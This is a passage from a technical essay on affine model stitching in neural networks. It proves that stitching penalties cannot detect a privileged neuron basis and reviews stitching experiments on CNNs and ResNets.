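# What affine model stitching can and cannot reveal about privileged bases

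## Model stitching and privileged bases: the background

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a small trainable map, then checks how well the combined network still does its task. The method goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), which swapped parts of convolutional neural networks (CNNs, the standard image-recognition design of the time) and called the results "Franken-CNNs".

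The term "privileged basis" comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A layer's neurons give one natural set of coordinate axes for describing its activity. This basis is privileged if something makes those axes different from a rotated set. Stitching is relevant because the joining map is itself a change of coordinates, so whether the neuron axes can affect the result depends on which maps the researcher allows.

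### Layers, neurons and coordinates

A typical layer first multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, which gives the pre-activation $z = Wx + b$. Adding the constant makes this step affine, though people usually call it linear. The layer then applies the same fixed function $\sigma$ to each entry of $z$ separately, which gives the post-activation $\sigma(z)$. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

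On a given input, the activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a vector in $n$-dimensional space. The neuron basis has one axis per neuron, so the fifth coordinate is the fifth neuron's activation. A change of basis describes the same vectors along other axes by multiplying each one by an invertible matrix $M$. Multiplying by $M^{-1}$ recovers the original coordinates, so no information is lost. With two neurons, for example, the new coordinates might be the sum and difference of their activations, and one of these may represent a property of the input that neither neuron represented alone.

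The linear step of a layer can be written equally well in any of these descriptions, but the effect of the ReLU depends on which one is used. For example, the ReLU turns the pre-activation $(3, -2)$ into $(3, 0)$. If we first rotate the pre-activation by a quarter turn, it becomes $(2, 3)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(3, -2)$ instead of $(3, 0)$.

In a CNN the activations also have a height and a width, and "neuron" here means a channel, one feature map across the whole image. A stitch between CNNs applies the same matrix to the channels at every position. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a stitch applies the same matrix to every token's vector.

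### The stitched model

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, $f$, and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver, $g$. The terms come from Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the sender's first $i$ layers and $g_{>j}$ for everything in the receiver after layer $j$. With a stitch $T$ at the cut between them, the stitched model is

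$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i},$$

read from right to left: the input passes through the sender's early layers, then the stitch, then the receiver's late layers. Both networks stay frozen and only $T$ learns. Many studies use two networks of one architecture, trained from different random starting weights, and cut both at the same depth, but neither condition is necessary. The construction has hardly changed since; *KLAS* (2026) defines it in the same way and uses it to trade accuracy against computing cost.

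Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, present training only the stitch as a compromise between training the receiver as well and using no stitch. If the receiver's layers could also adapt, the combined network might do well whatever the sender supplied. Without a stitch, it would fail even if the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons. A flexible enough stitch could also learn the task by itself, so they ran a control with an untrained, randomly initialised sender. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, which suggests that their linear stitches were not learning the task by themselves.

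The stitching penalty is the performance lost by stitching. In the definition of Bansal and colleagues, with $L$ a loss such as the test error and $\mathcal{S}$ the family of maps allowed as stitches,

$$\text{penalty} = \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} L(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}) - L(g).$$

A penalty of zero or less means that the receiver is at least as accurate with the sender's early layers as with its own. Baselines vary between studies. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the stitched model's accuracy from the average accuracy of the two original networks, while *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) often reports accuracy as a fraction of the receiver's. If the sender scores 93%, the receiver 91% and the stitched model 90%, the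 penalty is one point against the receiver and two against the average, and the relative accuracy is about 98.9%. Small differences between papers can therefore come from how the results are calculated.

There are two ways to find the stitch. In task loss matching, the researcher runs training data through the whole stitched model and adjusts $T$ by gradient descent to lower the task loss. The target can be the true labels or the receiver's own outputs; Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and saw no difference in their main findings. Direct matching ignores the task and makes the stitched activations resemble those the receiver would have produced itself:

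$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \rVert.$$

This can be solved as a least-squares problem, without gradient descent. The matrices $A$ and $B$ hold the sender's and receiver's activations, respectively, with one row per input. The best unrestricted linear map is $A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The best length-preserving map is $UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^{\top}B$.

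Direct matching penalizes every mismatch in proportion to its size, whether or not the receiver's later layers use that part of the signal. Task loss matching penalizes only mismatches that affect the output, so a stitch trained this way could discard a thousand random coordinates added to the sender's activations. But the stitch can also give the receiver activations unlike any the receiver would produce on its own, as long as the final outputs are correct. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, attribute several odd results of affine stitching to this lack of constraint.

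### Which maps the stitch may use

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual groups of transformations. Its six main groups don't include scaled permutations, but Godfrey and colleagues stitch with them because these are exactly the invertible linear maps that can be moved from one side of a ReLU to the other. The last column below shows the number of tunable parameters in a stitch between two 64-neuron layers.

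| Family | What the stitch may do | Continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | nothing | 0 |
| Permutation | reorder neurons | 0 |
| Scaled permutation | reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number | 64 |
| Orthogonal | rotate, possibly with a reflection | 2,016 |
| Invertible linear | also stretch and shear, without flattening any direction | 4,096 |
| Affine | any of these, plus a constant shift | 4,160 |

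Most of the families in the table are nested. The identity is a permutation, every permutation is both a scaled permutation and an orthogonal map, and both of those families lie inside the invertible linear maps, which lie inside the affine ones. The exceptions are the scaled permutations and the orthogonal maps, which overlap only in the plain permutations. Doubling one neuron is a scaled permutation, but it is not orthogonal because it changes lengths. A 45-degree rotation and a sign flip of one neuron are both orthogonal, but neither is a scaled permutation, since the rotation mixes two neurons and the scale factors must be positive. Researchers who train an affine stitch rarely enforce invertibility, and cannot when the layers have different widths, so they search a slightly larger family than the one in the table's last row.

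Enlarging the family of stitches cannot raise the best achievable penalty, because every stitch in the smaller family is still available. Reported penalties can still rise, because researchers fit the stitch on training data, score it on test data, and may not find the best one. Permutations are especially hard to optimize because gradient descent cannot step from one ordering to the next, so Godfrey and colleagues search over a continuous relaxation instead. If a permutation stitch does badly, either no good ordering exists or the search failed to find it.

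The choice of family also determines which differences between the networks are ignored. If the family consists of permutations, shuffling the sender's neurons does not change the best penalty, and the same is true of rotating its activations if the family consists of orthogonal maps. Bansal and colleagues present this as a convenience, since the experimenter can pick the invariance to suit the purpose. It is the central difficulty for anyone interested in the neuron axes, because a penalty that is unchanged by rotation cannot distinguish those axes from any other orthogonal axes.

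### What makes a basis privileged

The standard definition of a privileged basis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A basis is privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, typically a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate. The paper's examples are the neurons of CNNs and those in a transformer's MLP blocks, the sub-layers that apply such a nonlinearity. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input, have no privileged basis, because one could transform them by any invertible matrix and undo it in the next weights. The paper classes the residual stream, the running vector that every transformer layer reads from and adds to, with word embeddings.

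A privileged basis gives features (the properties of the input that a network represents) an incentive to line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues add that "This doesn't necessarily mean they will." A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They call this superposition, and it pushes features out of alignment with the neurons. They therefore treat a privileged basis as only the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

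Since then, people have used "privileged" for at least four claims: that the architecture singles out the axes, that activations are statistically unusual along them, that separately trained networks share them, and that single axes carry interpretable content. Without a qualifier, the word is best kept for the architectural claim, which can be checked by reading the network's equations. The other three need measurements, and some of the four claims can be true when others are false.

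Some coordinates can have unusual statistics even when the architecture gives no reason for it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a transformer with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values. They also computed the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. Models trained with random rotations built into the residual stream learned just as well, so the network did not need those axes. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately.

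Axis convergence means that individual neurons in one network have counterparts in separately trained networks, up to reordering. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested for it in *Convergent Learning* by pairing neurons one to one across networks. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, show why it should be distinguished from architectural privilege, since a network may need a suitable basis even if separately trained networks don't all find the same one. They randomly rotated the pre-activations of a small CNN's layers, froze each rotated layer and retrained the layers after it. Even after retraining, accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had been untrained, so the network did depend on its axes. But when they paired the neurons of separately trained networks as well as possible, the match barely improved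 even at 32 times the original width, and at all but the narrowest widths it was worse than between two untrained networks.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023), also on CNNs, supports convergence. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two studies made different comparisons. Brown and colleagues compared trained pairs with untrained pairs, whereas *Soft Matching Distance* compared networks in their original axes with the same networks after a rotation. Trained networks can match better in their original axes than in rotated ones and still be far from neuron-for-neuron copies.

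The same pattern appears in language models, even in the residual stream, where the architecture gives no reason to expect it. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another and scored the match on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. It was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training. A rotation optimised for the matching did much better than either, which is why the axes are called only "partially canonical". *Contravariance Theory* (2026) traces shared axes to the constraints of the task, a theoretical explanation that does not depend on what any single neuron means.

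Interpretable content is a separate matter because it requires an outside target, such as grammatical correctness, while convergence requires only a second network, as de Varda and colleagues point out. It is also currently the most contested of the four claims. The 2022 paper described cleanly interpretable neurons as rare in large language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that most neurons are legible, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found MLP neurons sparse and concisely describable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) complicates the finding on sparsity. Its tests of 23 open models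 showed that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. This whole debate concerns MLP neurons, whose basis is privileged by construction whichever side is right.

Stitching provides evidence about these claims only through a performance score. A low penalty with a permutation stitch would be good evidence for axis convergence, but it would not show what any of the matched neurons represent. A low penalty with an affine stitch is much harder to interpret, since the map may have mixed every neuron with every other. Interpreting any stitching result therefore requires asking whether it would have been different if the axes mattered.

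## Why an affine stitch cannot detect a privileged basis

A few lines of algebra prove that the best penalty an affine stitch can achieve is the same in the neuron basis as in any other basis, so using a different basis would not have changed the result.

Researchers wanted stitching to be insensitive to the choice of basis. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) credits Lenc and Vedaldi with inspiring the view that a comparison of representations should not penalize rotations, scalings or translations, because these leave the information content unchanged. Affine maps are still the usual choice for that reason, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adopts them as the accepted family in the literature.

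### Absorbing the stitch

Suppose the receiver's retained half begins with a linear step that has weights $W$ and constant $b$. The stitch turns the sender's activation vector $z$ into $Mz + c$, and the receiver then computes

$$W(Mz + c) + b = WMz + Wc + b = (WM)z + (Wc + b).$$

The right-hand side is again a linear step, with weights $WM$ and constant $Wc + b$. We can therefore delete the stitch, write these values into the receiver's first retained layer, and get a network that computes the same function on every input.

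So in a plain chain of layers, an affine stitch adds no new kind of computation. Training it amounts to adjusting the receiver's next layer, within limits that depend on $W$.

### The penalty does not depend on the basis

Write $h$ for the sender's activation vector at the cut and $Mh + c$ for the output of the stitch. Now replace the sender with a copy whose activations at the cut are $Qh$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. If the stitch for this copy has the matrix $MQ^{-1}$ and the same constant, its output is

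$$MQ^{-1}(Qh) + c = Mh + c.$$

The receiver gets exactly the same vector as before, on every input, so the outputs and the loss are the same too.

The argument also covers the best stitch, because it works in both directions. Every matrix $M$ for the original sender has a partner $MQ^{-1}$ for the copy, and every matrix $M'$ for the copy has a partner $M'Q$ for the original. The two senders can reach exactly the same set of losses, and therefore the same lowest one:

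$$\inf_{M,\,c} L\big(g_{>j}(MQh + c)\big) = \inf_{M,\,c} L\big(g_{>j}(Mh + c)\big).$$

The receiver's own loss $L(g)$ hasn't changed, so the penalty hasn't either.

The receiver's coordinates drop out in the same way. Suppose someone rewrites its retained half to take inputs in new coordinates, $Ry$ instead of $y$, with $R$ invertible. The first weights become $WR^{-1}$. A stitch with matrix $RM$ and constant $Rc$ then gives

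$$WR^{-1}(RMh + Rc) + b = W(Mh + c) + b,$$

which is what the receiver computed before.

A sender might have 64 neurons that each respond to one recognizable property of an image, while each neuron in a rotated copy responds to a blend of all 64 properties. The two have the same best affine penalty against any given receiver, so the penalty, whether it is zero or thirty points, is no evidence about which one the researcher has.

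This result concerns only the score. The two senders are easy to tell apart from their activations, since post-ReLU activations are never negative and a rotated copy's usually would be. Their stitch matrices also differ, with $M$ in one case and $MQ^{-1}$ in the other. But the matrix is hard to interpret, because different matrices can give the same good score. If $WN = 0$, replacing $M$ with $M + N$ changes nothing in a plain chain. Csiszárik and colleagues trained several stitches between the same two networks from different random starts and evaluated weighted averages of the matrices. The averages did about as well as the originals at most cuts, but not at the first three. The individual stitches were accurate there too, which suggests that training had produced quite different solutions.

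Training also may not find the best stitch. Csiszárik and colleagues note that local minima make any measured performance a lower bound on what a stitch could achieve. Rotating the sender might change which minimum the training reaches. Plain gradient descent avoids this problem when $Q$ is orthogonal, because two runs that start from the partner matrices $M$ and $MQ^{-1}$ and use the same data remain partners at every step. Adam doesn't avoid it, because it rescales the update to each weight separately, and both Csiszárik and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues trained their stitches with Adam. A difference that arose this way would come from the optimizer and would not be evidence about whether the networks' axes are privileged.

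### Depending on coordinates is not the same as privilege

A small example shows what a rotation does and does not reveal. A layer with two neurons has activations $a = (3, 1)$. A linear readout with weights $W = (2, -1)$ follows, and gives $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. Now rotate the activations by about 53 degrees with

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Qa = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \cdot 3 - 0.8 \cdot 1 \\ 0.8 \cdot 3 + 0.6 \cdot 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

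The frozen readout now gives $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 3 = -1$. If the readout can change with the activations, its new weights are $WQ^{-1} = (2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 = 5$. This works for every $a$, since $WQ^{-1}Qa = Wa$. A stitch with $M = Q^{-1}$ has the same effect without changing the readout, because it turns $(1, 3)$ back into $(3, 1)$.

The rotation changed the output from 5 to $-1$ even though everything after the cut is linear and no axis there is special. The weights $(2, -1)$, like all frozen weights, are specific to one coordinate system, so rotating a network's activations without changing anything else will nearly always damage it.

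A basis is privileged only if rotating the activations harms the network even when the weights can change to compensate. Elhage and colleagues applied this test to word embeddings in 2022. Brown and colleagues make the same point with a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Rotating its hidden layer by $O$ leaves $f$ unchanged if the second layer becomes $W_2 O^{-1}$, so a single hidden neuron could stand for anything.

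| After the rotation, the later weights | Only a linear step follows | A ReLU follows directly |
|---|---|---|
| stay frozen | the output changes | the output changes |
| may change | new weights restore the output exactly | in general, no new weights restore it |

Only the lower row distinguishes the two architectures. Csiszárik and colleagues remark that "trained models are not invariant for arbitrary rotations" of their activations. This is enough to explain why CKA, a similarity index that ignores rotations, is a poor objective for fitting a stitch, which was their purpose. But the remark is about frozen weights and is equally true of the linear readout above, so it is not evidence of privileged axes.

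Two experiments do belong in the lower row. One is the rotation test by Brown and colleagues, in which retraining the later layers did not restore the CNN's accuracy. In the other, from 2023, Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the test loss of about 3.02 nats hardly changed. If they had rotated only the stream, the model would almost certainly have failed, and they would have learned nothing about privilege.

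### Why the position of the cut matters

The invariance proof does not depend on the receiver's internals, but absorption depends on what comes right after the stitch. In a plain chain, each layer is a linear step followed by a ReLU, and researchers commonly cut after the ReLU. That ReLU is what makes the receiver's axes special at that depth, and it lies in the discarded half. The retained half begins with the next layer's linear step, $W$, which can be written equally well in any coordinates. The next ReLU acts only after $W$ has mixed the directions at the cut, and it singles out the axes of the next layer. The architecture of the retained half alone therefore cannot show which directions at the cut used to be neurons.

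The sender keeps its ReLU, so its final axes are privileged within its own half. This does not affect the penalty, because the stitch comes immediately afterwards and can apply any rotation to the result.

Some researchers cut before the ReLU instead. Csiszárik and colleagues did so in Tiny-10, a ten-layer CNN. The stitch then merges backwards, into the sender's last linear step. If that step computes $Vx + d$, we have

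$$M(Vx + d) + c = (MV)x + (Md + c).$$

The retained half now begins with a ReLU, so its output depends on the receiver's axes, and no weights come before that ReLU to absorb an $R^{-1}$. But the proof for the sender still holds, because an unrestricted stitch cancels $Q$ before the ReLU acts.

A nonlinear operation inside the stitch can break the proof. When two CNN layers differ in height and width, Balogh and Jelasity resize each feature map before applying the affine map. Linear resizing doesn't affect the proof, because it treats every channel alike and gives the same result before or after the channels are mixed. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, can affect it, because the maximum of a blend of two channels is usually not the blend of their maxima. Csiszárik and colleagues used max-pooling to shrink feature maps in a check that stitched layers at different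 depths. In that set-up, rotating the sender could change the best penalty, but only because of the nonlinearity they had added.

### How much of the next layer the stitch can overwrite

Let the receiver have $p$ neurons at the cut and $m$ in the next layer, so that $W$ has $m$ rows and $p$ columns. Every column of $WM$ is a combination of the columns of $W$. The stitch can therefore turn $W$ into any matrix $N$ we like only if those columns span the whole $m$-dimensional space, in other words if $W$ has full row rank. In that case the choice

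$$M = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}N$$

gives $WM = N$, and a suitable $c$ sets the constant to any value. The stitch can then overwrite the layer completely. Finding the best stitch is the same problem as finding the best replacement for the receiver's next linear step, and the original $W$ has no influence on the best penalty at all.

When the next layer is wider than the one at the cut, its weight matrix $W$ cannot have full row rank. For example, if one neuron feeds two with weights 1 and 2, the second neuron's input is always twice the first's before biases are added, whatever the stitch does. The receiver therefore imposes a constraint that the stitch cannot remove, but this constraint depends only on the set of vectors that $W$ can produce. $WR^{-1}$ produces the same set, so a shortage of rank limits absorption without making the penalty sensitive to the neuron basis.

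With convolutions, the stitch falls much further short of choosing the receiver's weights freely. A $3 \times 3$ convolution has a separate weight matrix for each of the nine positions in its window, $W_1, \dots, W_9$, and a channel-wise stitch multiplies each of them by the same matrix $M$, giving $W_1M, \dots, W_9M$. Between layers of 64 channels, $M$ has 4,096 entries and the filters have 36,864. The result is still a $3 \times 3$ convolution, so it absorbs the matrix part of the stitch exactly. But each new filter is a linear combination of the receiver's old ones, with the same coefficients for every output channel.

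Bansal and colleagues widened the stitch between two ResNet-18s from $1 \times 1$ to $3 \times 3$ and then up to $9 \times 9$, so that it could mix neighbouring positions as well as channels. The test error hardly changed, so mixing channels was evidently enough for that pair of networks.

The constant $c$ causes a small problem at the image border. Convolutions usually pad the image with zeros, and in a stitched CNN this happens after the stitch has added $c$. A window at the border therefore includes $c$ at fewer than nine positions, so no single constant in the next layer can reproduce the effect of $c$ across the whole image. Godfrey and colleagues left the constant out of their stitches, which avoids this problem.

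A channel-wise stitch also limits which $Q$ the invariance covers. Shuffling the pixels of a feature map is an orthogonal map of the whole activation, but, as Bansal and colleagues point out, a $1 \times 1$ stitch cannot undo it. If the penalty rose after such a shuffle, that would show that the receiver depends on the spatial arrangement. The neuron basis concerns the channels, however, and any invertible mixing of the channels leaves the penalty unchanged.

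Batch normalization looks like another obstacle, since it treats each channel separately. It standardizes a channel's values and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so it is not a fixed map. At inference it uses a stored mean $\mu$ and variance $v$:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

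where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With every symbol except $z$ fixed, this is an affine map, and it merges with the convolution next to it. The stitch of Bansal and colleagues is itself a $1 \times 1$ convolution with a batch normalization on either side, which at test time amounts to one affine map. They added the normalization only to make training easier.

The restriction to inference matters if someone rotates the channels before a batch normalization layer and then recomputes the layer's stored averages. The layer would then standardize the rotated channels instead of the original ones, which is a different function.

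### Residual networks

In a ResNet, absorption into a single layer usually fails. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) builds these networks from blocks of the form $y = F(x) + x$, with a ReLU after the addition. $F$ is a short stack of convolutions, and the added $x$ arrives along a skip path that has no weights. With a stitch in front of such a block, the output is

$$\sigma\big(F(Mh + c) + Mh + c\big).$$

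The first convolution in $F$ can absorb the stitch on its own path. On the skip path, $Mh + c$ goes to the addition and then to the ReLU, with no weights to absorb the stitch. If we delete the stitch and rewrite only the first convolution, we get $\sigma(F(Mh + c) + h)$, which is a different function.

With the earlier numbers, the difference is visible in a block where $F$ outputs zero, $h = (3, 1)$ and $M = Q^{-1}$. The stitch produces $(2.6, -1.8)$, and the block outputs $(2.6, 0)$. After the attempted merger, the block outputs $(3, 1)$.

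Some blocks are exceptions. Where the number of channels changes, the skip path may have a linear projection $W_s$, which can absorb the stitch by becoming $W_sM$. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* uses such projections only to match dimensions, so most blocks lack them. A block with enough spare channels between its two convolutions could also absorb the stitch. Since $h$ comes out of a ReLU and is never negative, the spare channels could carry it unchanged through the ReLU inside $F$, and the last convolution could then add the missing $(M - I)h + c$. In general, this takes as many spare channels as the block has inputs, and a standard block doesn't have that many.

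This contradicts Bansal and colleagues, who write that their stitch "can be folded into the adjacent model" and conclude that all their stitched models have the same architecture as the original networks. This is correct for their plain five-layer CNN, apart from the effect of the constant at the image border. It is wrong at most cuts in their ResNets, because they stitched between blocks, directly in front of a skip path. Their accuracy figures are unaffected, since they measured the stitched models as built. However, they also describe stitching as a sequence of good networks that leads from one trained network to another within a single architecture. That description doesn't hold for ResNets, because most of the networks in between have an extra layer.

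Even though absorption fails, the penalty still does not depend on the sender's axes. If we rotate the sender by $Q$ and use the stitch $MQ^{-1}$, both paths of the receiver's block get the same input as before. A ResNet illustrates the problem most clearly. Its skip path carries the coordinates at the cut directly to a ReLU in the retained half, so the receiver's axes are privileged even within that half. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that two ResNet-18s could be stitched at every cut they tried with little loss of accuracy. That low penalty is not a sign that the basis is not privileged, because it follows from the network's equations that the basis is privileged.

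A cut inside a block is an exception to the invariance, because the skip path carries the sender's $x$ around the stitch. The receiver then adds $x$, still in the sender's coordinates, to the output of its own half of $F$. Suppose the receiver is the sender with its two neurons swapped, and take $x = (3, 1)$ and $F(x) = (1, 0)$. The sender's block gives $(4, 1)$, so the receiver's should give $(1, 4)$. With a stitch inside $F$ that aligns the hidden neurons perfectly, the receiver's half of $F$ gives $(0, 1)$, but the skip path adds $(3, 1)$, so the result is $(3, 2)$. A stitch in front of the block would give the correct $(1, 4)$ by swapping the two coordinates of $x$.

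Published results on cuts inside residual blocks disagree. Bansal and colleagues stitched only between blocks and saw no reason to expect different results inside them. Csiszárik and colleagues described their results inside blocks as very similar, though harder to interpret. Godfrey and colleagues found generally higher penalties inside the blocks of both ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, even with an unrestricted channel-wise matrix, and could not explain why accuracy fell to chance at one such cut in ResNet-18. The algebra supports their general finding, but it also gives a reason not to treat the higher penalties as evidence of privileged axes. Even if no ReLU followed the addition, two networks that merely used different coordinates would be mismatched on the skip path, which would do the same damage.

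## What affine stitching does measure

An affine stitch works when some affine map turns the sender's activations into input from which the receiver gets the right answers. The sender's activations at the cut must therefore still contain the information the task needs, in a form that an affine map can recover. This requirement is restrictive because a large nonlinear network might recover information that no affine map can. The mapped activations need to match the receiver's own "only in the subspace that is relevant" to a low loss, as Bansal and colleagues put it.

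A failed stitch can be more informative than a successful one. If the receiver's activations were the sender's in other coordinates, so that $g_{\le j}(x) = Qf_{\le i}(x) + q$ for every input, the stitch with matrix $Q$ and constant $q$ would reproduce the receiver exactly, with no penalty. So if even the best affine stitch has a positive penalty, no such relation holds, and the networks differ in more than their axes.

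When a stitch fails, training may have missed a good map, as *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) points out. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitches between two copies of Tiny-10 from random starting matrices and 50 from the least-squares solution. Most reached similar accuracy, but training from random matrices sometimes got stuck, while training from the least-squares solution worked consistently well. A researcher can also test the training procedure by stitching the receiver to a randomly rotated copy of itself, where a perfect affine stitch is known to exist. If training misses that stitch, a failure between two different networks is weak evidence that no good map exists.

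### The founding experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver, an early CNN with five convolutional layers that sorts the photographs of the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories. They took one sender trained on ImageNet, one trained to recognize scenes from the Places dataset, and one trained on a mixture of the two. They trained every stitch on ImageNet with the task loss. AlexNet's own error was 43%, and the stitched models had these errors:

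| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a stitch, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi take this to mean that the channels of separately trained networks are not directly compatible. They are right, but incompatibility between frozen weights is not evidence of privileged axes.

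At the fifth layer, the penalty was 22 points for the Places sender and 7 for the ImageNet sender. If training found good stitches, a difference in axes cannot explain this gap, because the stitch could have undone it. The late layers of a scene classifier apparently lose some of the information needed to tell ImageNet's categories apart, or keep it in a form that an affine map cannot recover.

Bansal and colleagues tested networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they stitched pairs of ResNet-18s (at three widths), 164-layer ResNets, five-layer CNNs and vision transformers. The penalty was at most about three percentage points at any cut. They then stitched ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels, except for a final linear classifier, into one trained entirely with labels, and the penalty was at most about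 five points. Even a sender that had learned only to tell animals from objects, or had half its training labels randomized, was as good as an ordinary one in the first half of its layers.

The penalty can also be negative. A receiver trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when it used the early layers of a network trained on 25,000. Wide senders also improved narrow receivers, but not the reverse. The penalty therefore depends on both how good the sender's features are and whether the receiver can use them. A symmetric similarity index such as CKA cannot show which of two networks has the better features.

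In their control with an untrained sender, the penalty was low at the earliest cuts, evidently because the receiver's many remaining layers could do the task from random features. A low penalty at an early cut is therefore weak evidence that training gave the two networks anything in common. For this reason, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from a random network to quantify "unwanted learning".

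Csiszárik and colleagues compared task loss matching with least squares on three CNNs. They trained Tiny-10 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture but different starting weights. Task loss matching started from the least-squares stitch. On ResNet-20, it kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most cuts and 80% at the worst cut, which came after the first convolution. Least squares did fairly well at almost every cut in Tiny-10 and at the middle cuts of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other cuts.

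On Inception V1, stitches fitted by least squares kept at least 98.7% of the receiver's accuracy, and task-trained stitches kept at least 99.8%. Always guessing the more common answer already gives 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, so these figures are less impressive than they look. With a sender trained on ImageNet instead of CelebA, the task-trained stitch at the last cut kept 97.0%, which is about three quarters of the way from guessing to the receiver's accuracy.

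During task training, the outputs improved while the fit to the receiver's activations got worse. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried a weighted version of least squares that counted errors on large activations more heavily, which raised accuracy on Tiny-10 significantly. Errors on large positive values plausibly do the most harm because the ReLU after the cut discards negative values. The error weights apply to individual receiver neurons, so this version depends on the receiver's axes, which the ReLU already privileges.

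### Whether the stitch matrix reveals the axes

Rotating the sender leaves the best penalty unchanged but changes the matrix that achieves it, so the matrix might contain evidence missing from the penalty. If the neurons of two networks matched one to one, some good stitch would be close to a scaled permutation, with one large entry per neuron and zeros elsewhere.

Ordinary training does not favor such a matrix, but an L1 penalty does. It adds $\alpha\sum_{ij}|M_{ij}|$ to the loss, which pushes small entries to zero. With this penalty, the loss is no longer invariant to rotation. The entries of the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix have absolute values that sum to 2, but after a rotation by 45 degrees all four entries have size 0.71 and the sum is 2.83. A sender whose neurons match the receiver's could therefore get a lower total loss than a rotated copy of itself.

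Csiszárik and colleagues ran this experiment on Tiny-10. They trained stitches with increasing values of $\alpha$, set every entry below $10^{-4}$ to zero and recorded the share of zeros. With direct matching, accuracy dropped drastically once about 80 to 90% of the entries were zero. Task training performed better and still produced a meaningful alignment at that sparsity. They conclude that the relationship between two networks is "typically not of a combinatorial nature", meaning it is more than a pairing of neurons.

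How close a matrix with 90% zeros comes to a one-to-one match between neurons depends on the width of the layer. For 64 neurons, a permutation matrix has 98.4% zeros, and a matrix with 90% zeros still connects each receiver neuron to about six sender neurons on average. Tiny-10's first layers have only 16 neurons, so 90% zeros leaves an average of 1.6 sender neurons for each receiver neuron.

The result is also hard to interpret for other reasons. An L1 penalty shrinks the entries it keeps, so part of the lost accuracy may come from weakened connections instead of missing ones. A matrix can also be sparse because it ignores some neurons completely, so sparsity alone does not show that the remaining neurons match. Most importantly, the experiment had no control that repeated the measurement after a random rotation of the sender's activations. If accuracy collapsed at a lower share of zeros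 after the rotation, the original axes would be better than arbitrary ones for sparse stitching. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that a strict pairing was not enough, and whether the neuron axes helped at all remains unknown.

The matrix is also not unique when the receiver ignores some directions. Suppose its next linear step uses only the sum of two activations. Then these three stitches are equally good:

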